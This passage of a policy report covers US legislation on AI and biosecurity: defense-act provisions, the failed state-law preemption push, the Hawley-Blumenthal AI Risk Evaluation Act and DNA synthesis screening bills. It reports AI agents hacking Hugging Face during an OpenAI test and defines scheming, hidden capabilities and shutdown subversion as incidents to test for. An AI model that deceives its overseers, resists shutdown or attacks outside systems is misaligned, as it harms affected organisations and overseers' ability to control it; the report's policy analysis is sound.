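| Fiscal 2026, section 1513 | Security standards for AI the Pentagon buys | Secretary of Defense | Progress report in June 2026 | The Pentagon's AI suppliers |
| Fiscal 2026, section 1535 | Forecasts and policy for future AI | Senior defense officials | Report by January 31, 2027 | None |

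Competition with China explains more of the biotechnology provisions than fear of AI-assisted terrorism does. Bloomberg Law's *Biotech Eyed as Key National Security Capability in Defense Law* (2026) describes the act as an investment in a technology that a commission set up by Congress calls the "next battlefield" between the two countries. Competing with China in biotechnology generally calls for more biological data and more capable AI, some of which people who fear AI-assisted weapons may want to keep from the public. The two aims can fit together, as they do in the access tiers of section 245, but a vote to compete with China is poor evidence that a member also wants to guard against AI-assisted weapons.

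### What gets through, and what does not

Section 245 started in a House subcommittee. The House Armed Services Committee published a draft that listed it as section 1521, under data management in the part of the bill on cyberspace. The committee's fact sheet, *Innovation and Technology*, described it in one line as a requirement for the "effective and responsible use of biological data." The House passed its bill, the *Streamlining Procurement for Effective Execution and Delivery and National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), on September 10, 2025. The final act places the provision among the sections on research and keeps its original heading.

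Hardly anyone had a reason to oppose the measure. It needed no waiver from another committee and cost technology companies nothing. Members who wanted the military to use more AI and members who worried about Chinese biotechnology could both support it.

Negotiators also kept section 1535's steering committee of senior officers in the version they released on December 7, 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). An earlier version had defined AGI as systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks," as the legal publication Lawfare noted, but the final text leaves the term undefined. This avoids a dispute over the definition, and it also lets the Pentagon decide for itself what it should prepare for.

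The BIOSECURE Act became law on the second attempt. In September 2024 the House voted 306 to 81 for a stand-alone version that named five companies with Chinese ties. Opponents objected that Congress was punishing particular firms without giving them a hearing. Congress left the bill out of the fiscal 2025 act. To get a law, the sponsors gave up certainty about which firms would be listed. The version enacted a year later names no companies, and a firm that officials propose to add under the broader criteria gets notice and a chance to respond.

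In October 2025 the Senate passed a defense bill containing the GAIN AI Act, another measure that would have burdened companies. It would have required makers of advanced AI chips to offer them to American buyers before exporting them to China and certain other countries. Its supporters included Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren. Nvidia, the leading chipmaker, lobbied against it, the White House opposed it, and negotiators left it out of the final act.

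So a national security measure with sponsors from both parties passed one chamber as part of a must-pass bill, yet still failed once a rich company had enough reason to fight it. This is only one case, and chip exports are a separate dispute, but it is a bad sign for anyone who hopes that a national security justification will get a duty on AI developers through the NDAA.

### The attempt to block state laws

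The biggest argument about AI in the fiscal 2026 bill was over whether federal law should preempt, or override, state law, but the preemption language was never added. Republicans had already tried preemption in the 2025 budget bill. The House version banned enforcement of many state AI laws for 10 years, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the ban.

In November, Republican lawmakers tried again to preempt state AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, wanted to add preemption to the defense bill. President Trump publicly urged Congress to put a single federal standard in the bill or pass one separately. Most Democrats opposed this, as did some Republican governors and senators, including Hawley. In early December, Scalise said that leaders would look for another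 place for the language. Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11 and the defense act a week later.

In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Congress had not enacted a similar requirement, so a federal ban on enforcing such state laws, with nothing to replace them, would have removed one of the few binding duties of this kind in the country.

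Supporters of preemption reasonably argue that the federal government should be in charge, because weapons of mass destruction are a national problem, California's government has no classified intelligence on terrorist groups, and a company might have to follow dozens of different state rules. These reasons support a federal duty on developers, which the moratorium that the Senate voted down did not contain.

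The failure also suggests a limit on what leaders can attach to a must-pass bill. They can add provisions that members mildly dislike, but they take a bigger risk with any provision that might lose them the votes to pass the whole bill, and preemption divided the majority party.

### The fiscal 2027 bills

Congress considered two versions of the fiscal 2027 act during 2026. The House Armed Services Committee approved H.R. 8800 on June 4, after heated debates on the war with Iran and on how the Pentagon buys equipment, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who chairs the Senate committee, reported S. 4784 to the full Senate on June 15.

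The chambers differ on AI mainly in how much they leave to the Pentagon. The House text defers more to the department's own directive, while the Senate committee would put the review of autonomous weapons into law. Besides its rules on human judgment and prohibited uses, the Senate bill requires testing and validation and creates a central repository for incident reports, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee. If officials kept it honestly, the repository could give Congress a record of how military AI fails.

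*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon, which gave senators reason to want a statute. But the review covers only the military's own systems, so it would not show whether a commercial model could help make nerve gas.

The same committee also ordered a briefing on "artificial intelligence enabled biological threat detection." Here AI is a defensive tool, perhaps software that detects signs of an outbreak or an attack earlier than people would. A briefing is about the lightest duty Congress can impose, since officials need not change a program or publish anything. Members could still use it to ask whether AI is also making attacks easier to carry out.

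On AI more broadly, the committee directed the Defense Department to build a department-wide system for deploying AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision, "at scale and speed." It also directed the department to set security standards for those agents and to study whether people who rely on AI lose essential military skills.

A subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee would allow regional hubs where the military and its partners could evaluate weapon systems and new technologies. The hubs would give the government more places to test what it buys, but no power to test products that companies plan to release to the public.

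In its March 2026 proposals for the Senate bill, With Honor (2026), an organization that supports military veterans in Congress, suggested adding dealing with threats from AGI to the duties of the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Like the work of the steering committee in section 1535, this would be a government duty, but a standing one that might continue after the committee ends in 2027.

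Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the defense bill, Gold (2026) reported in September in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a promise by rival AI companies to slow down together could violate it. That month, Amodei called on the industry to slow AI development, and OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to do so, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. An exemption might make such cooperation on safety legally easier. It would not require any company to cooperate, and a badly written one might protect collusion unrelated to safety.

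Other members wanted to use the NDAA for other purposes. In mid-November, senators still saw it as a chance to pass online safety legislation (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

The bill was also still part of the dispute over the war with Iran. In July, Adam Smith of Washington, the senior Democrat on the House committee, had argued that supporting anything in defense meant "de facto supporting this war with no end in sight" (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

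Congress had not passed a final act as of December 3, 2026. That day, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step toward combining the defense bill with short-term government funding in a single year-end package, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). Thune said the defense bill had come together well enough to pass if it had a "legislative vehicle for it to ride on," and he chose a shell bill. Congress commonly uses this maneuver. The fiscal 2026 act passed as S. 1071, which began as a bill to remove a man's remains from a national cemetery in Texas.

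Government funding was due to run out on December 11. The negotiators were considering a Democratic proposal to block money for offensive operations against Iran, and it was unclear whether Trump and the House Republicans would accept it. If the negotiators cannot agree before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the bill will expire, along with its review of autonomous weapons and its briefing on biological threats. Democrats, who won the House in November, would then write the next House version.

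## The Hawley and Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act

On September 29, 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, which would impose the kind of duty on AI developers that Congress has kept out of its defense acts. Companies would have to submit their most powerful models to an Energy Department testing program, and could not release a model if they refused. In their 2023 framework, the two senators had called for a licensing system right away. Their bill would instead make testing compulsory and have Congress decide about licenses after seeing the results.

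### What developers would have to do

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would give the secretary of energy 90 days after enactment to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The program would cover AI systems whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold that Romney's group used. The secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only through a joint resolution, which both chambers must pass and the president must normally sign. Changing the threshold would therefore be about as hard as passing a new law.

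Anyone who builds, owns or "substantially modifies" such a system would have to participate in the program and give the secretary, on request, whatever the program needs. This could include the system's code, training data, weights and details of its architecture. With the weights, federal testers could run a model on their own computers, and even retrain it to see what it would do without its safeguards. Romney's bill would instead have had companies test their own models and send in the results.

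A developer that did not comply could not deploy its system, either by publishing the weights or by otherwise providing access to the system outside its own custody. It would also be fined at least $1 million for each day of violation, a sum that was the maximum in Romney's bill.

The testers would have to attack each model with methods at least as strong as real "jailbreaks," the tricks people use to get around safeguards. They would also arrange independent assessments where feasible, give each company a formal report on the risks they found, and recommend ways to contain a dangerous system.

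Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight. The plan would recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically. Because the program could take 90 days to start, officials might have only nine months of test results when they wrote the first plan. They would update the plan every year, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

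These recommendations would not bind anyone until Congress passed a second law. This makes S. 2938 easier to vote for than a licensing bill, but its supporters would probably need 60 Senate votes twice. In return, Congress would get its own evidence. In July 2023 the senators had to rely on Anthropic's account of what its biosecurity study had found, but with this program they could have asked federal scientists.

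### No passing grade

Some early coverage described the bill as an approval system. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that companies could not deploy a model commercially until it met the bill's safety criteria. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* also referred to testing and approval, and quoted Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI."

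The bill is weaker than that because it sets no safety criteria. A company that participated and handed over what the secretary asked for could release a model that had done badly on every test. The under secretary Romney proposed could have prohibited that release.

Ball's complaint still has some basis, since the bill does not specify when a company has finished participating. Suppose a company hands over everything in March and wants to release its model in April, but the testers have a backlog until September. If the secretary decided that participation included waiting for the test report, the company would have to delay the release or risk the fine. The bill sets no deadline for the testers and provides no new funding, so an understaffed program could delay a model for months even if no one had judged it dangerous.

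| | Romney bill, 2024 | Hawley and Blumenthal bill, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Commerce Department | Energy Department |
| Who runs the tests | The developer, with officials reviewing the results | The government, with outside assessors where feasible |
| Risks tested | CBRN and cyber only | Weapons use, loss of control, infrastructure, civil liberties, competition and jobs |
| Grounds for blocking a release | Officials find the safeguards insufficient | The developer does not participate or withholds materials |
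| Time limit for officials | 90 days for a review | None |
| Fine | Up to $1 million a day | At least $1 million a day |
| Prison | Up to 10 years for defying a prohibition | None |

In *Review*, a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, Coyle (2025) accepted that the bill would not let the Energy Department regulate AI developers. But he argued that compulsory disclosure backed by fines was regulation in practice, and was certain to become formal regulation. That prediction is reasonable, since the bill openly orders the department to recommend licensing requirements, though Congress would still have to adopt them.

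### Weapons use, loss of control and jobs

The program's main task would be to collect data on how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident." The bill defines this as an incident that involves any of the following:

- a loss of control;
- a risk of "weaponization" by foreign adversaries, designated terrorist groups abroad or anyone else who counts as an adversary of the US government;
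- a threat to critical infrastructure;
- "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets";
- scheming, in which an AI system deceives the people who design or run it, for example by hiding what it can do;
- an attempt at any of these.

The bill does not contain the words "biological," "chemical," "radiological" or "nuclear." It uses "weaponization" twice without defining it, and the term could mean a cyberattack as easily as a pathogen. Whether a misuse counts also depends on whether the person responsible is an adversary of the US government, which lawyers could dispute in a case like the anthrax letters of 2001. The FBI concluded that an American scientist at an Army laboratory had sent them. The bill does not require testers to measure uplift.

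The bill covers loss of control in much more detail, with seven alternative definitions. One is subverting a shutdown mechanism, which would be alarming. Another is deviating from rules that designers or operators have set, which a customer service chatbot does when it ignores an instruction to discuss only refunds. Nearly every model would produce thousands of such incidents, so the testers would need their own severity scale to make the data useful.

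The item on jobs is harder still to test. Researchers can put a model in a simulated computer network and watch whether it tries to break out, but no laboratory test will show how many jobs employers will cut because of it. Read literally, the item also covers only simultaneous damage to civil liberties, competition and labor markets, because it joins them with "and", though the senators probably meant any of the three.

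The sponsors emphasized different dangers in different places. Their memo to Axios gave loss of control and weaponization by adversaries as examples, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*. The public announcement, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), instead named national security, civil liberties and labor protections. Blumenthal's statement mentioned infrastructure, labor markets and civil liberties, and Hawley wrote on X about American jobs.

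S. 2938 is therefore a general AI safety proposal that includes weapons risk. At the July 2023 hearing, Blumenthal had combined the dangers of misuse and loss of control, but the bill lists them as different kinds of incident. It assigns testing for both to one program.

The bill's boldest provisions concern "artificial superintelligence," which it defines as AI that can pursue broad objectives on its own for long periods, match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that escape human control. The program would help Congress judge whether AI systems might reach superintelligence, and would draft options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization."

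### The Energy Department as evaluator

Hawley and Blumenthal most likely chose the Energy Department to run the program because of its nuclear work, though the bill includes no explanation. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration oversees Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the laboratories that design and maintain American nuclear weapons. Scientists there have security clearances, supercomputers and secure buildings. They can also test whether a model reveals secrets about warheads, which an AI company can't do alone because testers have to know the secrets and most company employees are not allowed to.

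The department had already done some of this work voluntarily. In August 2025 Anthropic said that it had worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration to develop a classifier that distinguishes worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, and that the classifier was 96 percent accurate in preliminary tests.

In October 2026 Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a rival framework under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would set standards for frontier models. A committee aide accepted part of the case for the bill, saying that testing a model's ability to design a biological or nuclear weapon might require national security expertise, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). But the aide thought outside testers might be better suited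 to checking whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments.

That division of labor shows the main weakness in choosing the Energy Department. Its laboratories are an excellent place to test whether AI can help with nuclear weapons and a good place to test for some biological risks, but they have no special knowledge of civil liberties or hiring. If Congress gave them the whole list, they would probably concentrate on what they know best, and the program might in practice test mainly for weapons risks, although the bill is much broader.

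The department might also have a conflict of interest. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics complained that it put promotion first. Congress split the commission in 1974, moving safety to a new regulator, and the Energy Department took over the rest of its work three years later. The department now has a stake in AI because its laboratories use AI companies' models in their research. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* pointed out that President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also sought faster permits for data centers and more energy to run them. Officials with those goals may not want to publicize bad news about a leading model. Much of the testing would be classified, and the bill does not require them to publish the results.

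A program that could collect the weights of every leading American model would also be a very attractive target for spies. The nuclear laboratories have more experience than most organizations at guarding secrets, but in July 2025 hackers got into some of the National Nuclear Security Administration's systems through a flaw in Microsoft SharePoint. The Department of Energy described the effect as minimal. The bill sets no security standards for the materials the program would hold.

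Coyle also worried that the bill does not stop the department from sharing companies' information, either by choice or under the Freedom of Information Act. This is less serious than it sounds, because the Freedom of Information Act already exempts trade secrets and classified material, and another federal law makes it a crime for officials to leak trade secrets. The sponsors could add a sentence to the bill confirming these protections without giving anything up.

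### Support and objections

Americans for Responsible Innovation supported the bill at once. In *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, MacKenzie writes that the group's president, Brad Carson, contrasted the bill with a year in which Congress had debated whether to eliminate AI rules. The group's announcement described the bill as requiring tests for weaponization and loss of control but did not mention civil liberties, though Carson spoke of protecting families and the workforce as well as national security.

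In November 2025 MIRI published an analysis of the bill whose author found only "a handful of small issues" in it. The author especially liked the requirement to disclose information before deployment and thought the bill could set a precedent for imposing burdens on AI development when necessary. The author also saw the nationalization clause as a sign that the sponsors took superintelligence seriously.

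One of the gaps it identified seems large. Developers would not have to disclose anything before they began training a model or used it internally, although MIRI had asked Romney's group in 2024 for tests throughout development. The bill defines a developer to include a company that takes steps to start a training run, so the secretary could arguably demand information early. But the company would not have to tell the secretary that the run was happening.

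The author also asked for the permanent plan to explain how the United States would make sure nobody built superintelligence abroad, most likely through international agreements. The bill could keep unevaluated foreign models out of American commerce but could not stop foreign companies from building them.

The bill also has no standing system for reporting incidents after a model is released. It defines adverse incidents in detail, but a developer whose model caused one would have to tell the government only if the secretary asked. Aviation regulators certify aircraft before they fly and also investigate crashes, and it would be sensible to treat AI models the same way.

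Free-market critics thought the bill went much too far. Reason argued that companies would spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their products instead of keeping America ahead in AI, and that Hawley exaggerated the threat to jobs. The direct costs would probably be small for a company that can afford to train a model above the threshold, although an open-ended delay could be expensive. Reason also found the nationalization clause ominous. The clause only orders officials to write down options, and taking over a company would require another act of Congress, but investors could reasonably dislike a standing federal plan for doing so.

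### The September 2026 letter

Almost a year after introducing the bill, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote. By then AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. The senators wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" hacking public websites had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do, and that industry-led evaluations were not enough (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The argument had shifted from the bioweapons warning of 2023 to loss of control and cyberattacks, and the senators could point to actual incidents.

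A few days earlier, on September 9, Blumenthal (2026) had made a similar case in a letter to Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose agents had hacked the AI firm Hugging Face. He cited a report in *The New York Times* that OpenAI had given outside auditors data on only one week of the agents' activity. He wrote that this showed the need for "vigorous, mandatory independent auditing," of the kind his bill would require.

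That overstates the bill, which calls for independent assessments only "to the extent feasible." But the bill would help with the problem he described, because the secretary could demand records that a company had kept from private auditors, and refusing would cost the company at least $1 million a day.

The bill is less well designed to prevent such a hack. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) reported that the attack on Hugging Face came out of a test OpenAI was running. The bill's ban applies only when a company gives outsiders access to a model. Federal testers might have noticed warning signs in an earlier model, but the bill would not have required OpenAI to wait for them before testing its agents. At a Senate hearing on September 30, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, recommended mandatory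 evaluations during development and internal use. S. 2938 would need an amendment to guarantee those.

Blumenthal asked for support for the bill at the same hearing. Hawley, who chaired the hearing, focused on a new proposal to make AI companies liable for reckless design, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Liability could apply to a hack during internal testing, which the deployment ban would not cover. However, it would apply only after someone had been harmed, and it would not give Congress any test data.

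The senators' request does not seem to have brought a vote any closer. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, there was no timetable for one in mid-September, and House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would not act on AI before the election.

LegisLetter's bill tracker page *S. 2938* listed two cosponsors in June 2026, Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, who had joined in March. No other senator appears to have signed on by early December. Although the Energy Department would run the program, the Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee. Neither Hawley nor Blumenthal sits on that committee, but Blackburn does, and she chairs a subcommittee. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that she might have enough influence to get the bill considered, but warned that opposition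 from the AI industry could stop it.

The committee, which Ted Cruz chairs, does not appear to have marked up or voted on the bill as of early December 2026. The bill will expire when this Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first.

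## Biosecurity hearings and gene synthesis bills

On July 18, 2023, a week before Amodei warned senators about biological weapons, Ed Markey and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, introduced two Senate bills on the same danger. Both would have assigned work to the federal health department and imposed no requirements on AI companies. Members of Congress later turned to the companies that make synthetic DNA, which an attacker might need to act on an AI model's advice. By December 2026 they had written several bipartisan bills on DNA synthesis, but no federal law required those companies to check all their orders.

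### The Markey and Budd bills

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023) would have required one official, the assistant secretary for preparedness and response at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), to assess whether people could use AI, "intentionally or unintentionally," to develop new pathogens or biological or chemical weapons. The bill set no deadline. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* describes including the findings in the National Health Security Strategy as a requirement, but the bill says only that the work "may include" a summary of them there. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, and Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, joined the effort in the House, according to Akin Gump's *Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023).

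Markey and Budd's other bill would require the health secretary to write a strategy for dealing with the misuse of AI. The version they reintroduced in February 2025, the U.S. Senate's *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats* (2025), would give the secretary 180 days. The strategy would have to identify gaps in the public health system and propose ways to fill them. It would also have to address, at a minimum, the development of biological weapons and the design of viruses and bacteria that resist treatment.

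The risk assessment bill got further, though in a weaker form. On July 20, 2023, the Senate health committee voted 17 to 3 for a broad pandemic preparedness bill, S. 2333, as the American Hospital Association's *Senate committee advances bill to reauthorize preparedness programs* reported. The bill directed the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to report on the health risks of AI, and HHS to tell Congress how it had responded, according to the Office of Senator Edward Markey's *HELP Committee Advances Senator Markey's Provisions to Guard Against Health Risks* (2023). Legilist's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness and Response Act* (2023) shows no action on S. 2333 after it was placed on the Senate's calendar, the list of bills ready for the floor. The strategy bill never left committee in 2023 or 2024. Its 2025 successor, S. 501, was still in committee in mid-2026,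 according to PolicySoup's *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats* (2025).

The sponsors' evidence was thin, though asking officials for a plan does not require much proof of a danger. The announcement from Senator Ted Budd's office, *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats* (2025), cited a study in which AI designed highly toxic compounds, an exercise by students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and a newspaper report that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had given instructions for a biological attack. In the MIT exercise, chatbots took less than an hour to name possible pandemic pathogens and suggest how to acquire them, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. None of this evidence measured uplift. The announcement did not mention the controlled trials by RAND and OpenAI,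 which had been public for a year.

Markey and Eshoo introduced a more demanding bill that same week in July 2023, the Securing Gene Synthesis Act. It would have directed HHS to require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders, and would have required anyone buying it with federal money to use sellers that did so. Within days, the health committee included only an instruction to HHS to update its screening guidance in its own bill, with no requirement for companies.

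### The December 2025 hearing

On December 17, 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's oversight subcommittee held a hearing called "Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology." Its chairman, John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican and physician, praised AI's promise for patients and said the government had to keep checking whether its safeguards were adequate.

Jassi Pannu, a physician at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gave the members a more precise account of the danger than the senators had heard in 2023. Pannu (2025) distinguished chatbots from biological AI models, which learn from data such as DNA sequences and protein structures. She said chatbots could let more people carry out an attack. Biological models, which expert scientists mostly use, could raise "the ceiling of harm" by helping to design something worse than what exists in nature. She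 thought officials had neglected biological models, which developers often released without basic safety assessments.

Pannu asked Congress to do five things:

1. Let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, define the small group of biological models that endanger society. It would revise the definition at least every six months.
2. Pay CAISI to keep track of what chatbots, AI agents and laboratory robots can do in biology.
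3. Have the White House science office decide which biological data need access controls. Her own team had proposed five levels, with the strictest for the most dangerous data.
4. Make sure the National Institutes of Health (NIH) covers AI-designed organisms in its new biosafety rules. The existing rules assume that a scientist chose each genetic change, so it is unclear when a human expert has to review a design that came from a model.
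5. Pass a law on gene synthesis, the manufacture of DNA from a digital sequence.

These recommendations mostly call for government action, although she suggested that developers of some future virus-design models might have to keep their code or weights private. She pointed out that no federal law required the leading AI companies to report their biological safety tests to CAISI, but her five requests did not include such a requirement.

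The House Energy and Commerce Committee's Republican majority published an account of the hearing, *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology*, that includes questions from three of its members. Crenshaw, who had backed the 2023 risk assessment bill, said members had talked a lot about "scary things" and asked how AI could help identify biological threats. Diana Harshbarger of Tennessee asked about early warning signs of misuse. Matthew McKnight, a witness who worked on detecting pathogens, told her about software that examines DNA samples for signs of genetic engineering.

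In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research. Russ Fulcher of Idaho asked which of its gene synthesis provisions would stop these threats and what else Congress should do. Pannu replied that the order called for a national law requiring screening, and that Congress could pass one. She added that the White House had not yet released its policies defining dangerous research on pathogens. None of the three exchanges was about imposing duties on companies that build AI models.

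The Democrats attacked the administration's record on public health in their opening statements. Yvette Clarke of New York, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said that Trump and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had "decimated America's preparedness tools for pandemics." Clarke (2025) listed canceled research grants, cuts to the HHS workforce, three deaths from measles and the coming loss of health insurance subsidies. She also asked how anyone could take seriously "any bipartisan effort to talk about AI risks" after Trump had signed his order against state AI laws six days earlier.

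Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the full committee, said he had "very real concerns" about AI and biological weapons. But Pallone (2025) said he could not understand why Republicans would hold a hearing on "hypothetical future threats from AI" and not on a measles outbreak in at least 13 states. He argued that the order against state laws would make the biological risks from AI worse. He said "nothing we do here is going to matter" until Republicans held the administration to account.

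Some of these points were relevant to the subject. Vaccines, hospitals and disease surveillance are useful whether a virus comes from an animal or a laboratory, and Markey and Budd's strategy bill rested on the same idea. The complaint about state laws bore directly on it, since California's SB 53 covered weapons risk. But neither Democrat's opening statement proposed a federal rule for AI developers or DNA sellers, and the fight over insurance subsidies had little to do with AI or DNA sales.

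Health security was plainly a partisan issue at this hearing, although Markey had said in 2023 that it "isn't a Democrat or Republican issue" (Office of Senator Edward Markey, *Sens. Markey, Budd Announce Legislation to Assess Health Security Risks of AI*, 2023). Nobody featured in these accounts denied that AI might help with biological weapons, but members disagreed about whether the subject deserved their time while the administration was cutting health programs, and whether they could trust that administration to carry out whatever they passed. Oversight hearings encourage such arguments because the minority has few other chances to make the majority listen. Members of both parties worked together more easily on individual bills about DNA.

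### From AI models to DNA orders

Interest in DNA orders predates chatbots. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, and within a few years private groups had written screening software for DNA companies to use voluntarily. In 2009 some of those companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to agree on common safeguards.

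AI gave the federal government a new reason to act on gene synthesis. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which officials presented as a way to manage AI's risks while keeping its benefits. Under the framework, federally funded buyers were to use only companies that screened, and companies attested to their own compliance. President Trump's May 2025 order called for stronger screening rules and a plan to cover buyers with no federal money. His administration's AI Action Plan also treated screening as a safeguard, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. Screening therefore kept White House support under Trump, although Biden's reporting rule for large AI models ended with the change of president.

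Concentrating on DNA makes practical sense because a sequence produced by an AI model is only data until somebody makes the molecule. Controls on the models themselves can also fail. One analysis in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* examined 57 leading AI tools for biology and found that 61.5 percent of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source, so nobody can recall them. Researchers also retrained the genetic model Evo 2 on 110 of the human viruses that its makers had left out of its training data, which restored a modest part of the missing ability.

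Screening involves two checks. The seller compares the requested sequence with a list of "sequences of concern," which are genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and verifies the customer's identity and legitimate use for the material. The seller needs both checks because a vaccine laboratory, for example, may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus. Most orders raise no concern. If one does, a specialist reviews it, and the company may ask questions, refuse the order or report it. Keeping records lets investigators trace a sequence that got through.

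More than 30 leading companies had committed to screening by the time of Pannu's testimony. Because the system is voluntary, companies can skip screening to save money, and a buyer with bad intentions can look for one that does. Laboratories can also buy benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA on the premises, so any complete rule has to cover sellers of these machines as well as sellers of DNA.

### The bills to make screening compulsory

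On January 29, 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). It would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for everyone, including foreign sellers, who sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or the machines that make it, to people in the United States. Sellers would have to screen sequences and customers, whether or not the buyer received federal money.

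The bill would also require sellers to be able to send information about suspicious orders to a shared system without exposing their customers' secrets. This is meant to help catch buyers who split an order among several companies so that none of them sees the whole order. Inspectors would audit companies and test them at random by posing as malicious customers. Universities with good records could get faster reviews, and clearly harmless products would be exempt from customer checks. The Commerce Department would have to update the rules at least every two years.

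A company that broke the rules could face a fine of up to $750,000, and an individual up to $500,000. A court could also order the company to stop. The maximum company fine would be serious for a small DNA company, but it is far below the daily fine of at least $1 million in Hawley and Blumenthal's AI bill. The enforcement section mistakenly refers to a grace period in a subparagraph that doesn't exist. The bill also has no express rule on keeping records of orders, although auditors could hardly work without them.

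The findings in S. 3741 say that gene synthesis and "the ability to design novel nucleic acid sequences" are becoming easier to obtain, which may increase the risk of new pathogens. The bill does not mention artificial intelligence, so Cotton and Klobuchar could win over a colleague who thought the talk of AI-enabled terrorism was exaggerated. Cotton presented the bill as protection for American biotechnology, while Klobuchar talked about preventing biological weapons.

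DNA companies including Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks endorsed the bill, according to *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026). Companies that already pay for screening would gain from a rule that forced cheaper rivals to do the same. Nvidia, by contrast, had fought the export bill, which would have reduced its sales. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) lists industry support as one reason the idea gained momentum, alongside bipartisan concern about national security and biosecurity incidents. She also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its own regulator. For example, large DNA companies could favor standards that their own software already meets and a newcomer's does not.

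Congress made more progress with H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, which would not regulate anyone. Sponsored by Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, and Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, the bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) research screening and help develop voluntary standards. Republican leaders brought it to the floor on July 20, 2026, under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, according to the Congressional Record's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026). The House passed it, as the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee reported in *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*. The committee describes the bill as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation."

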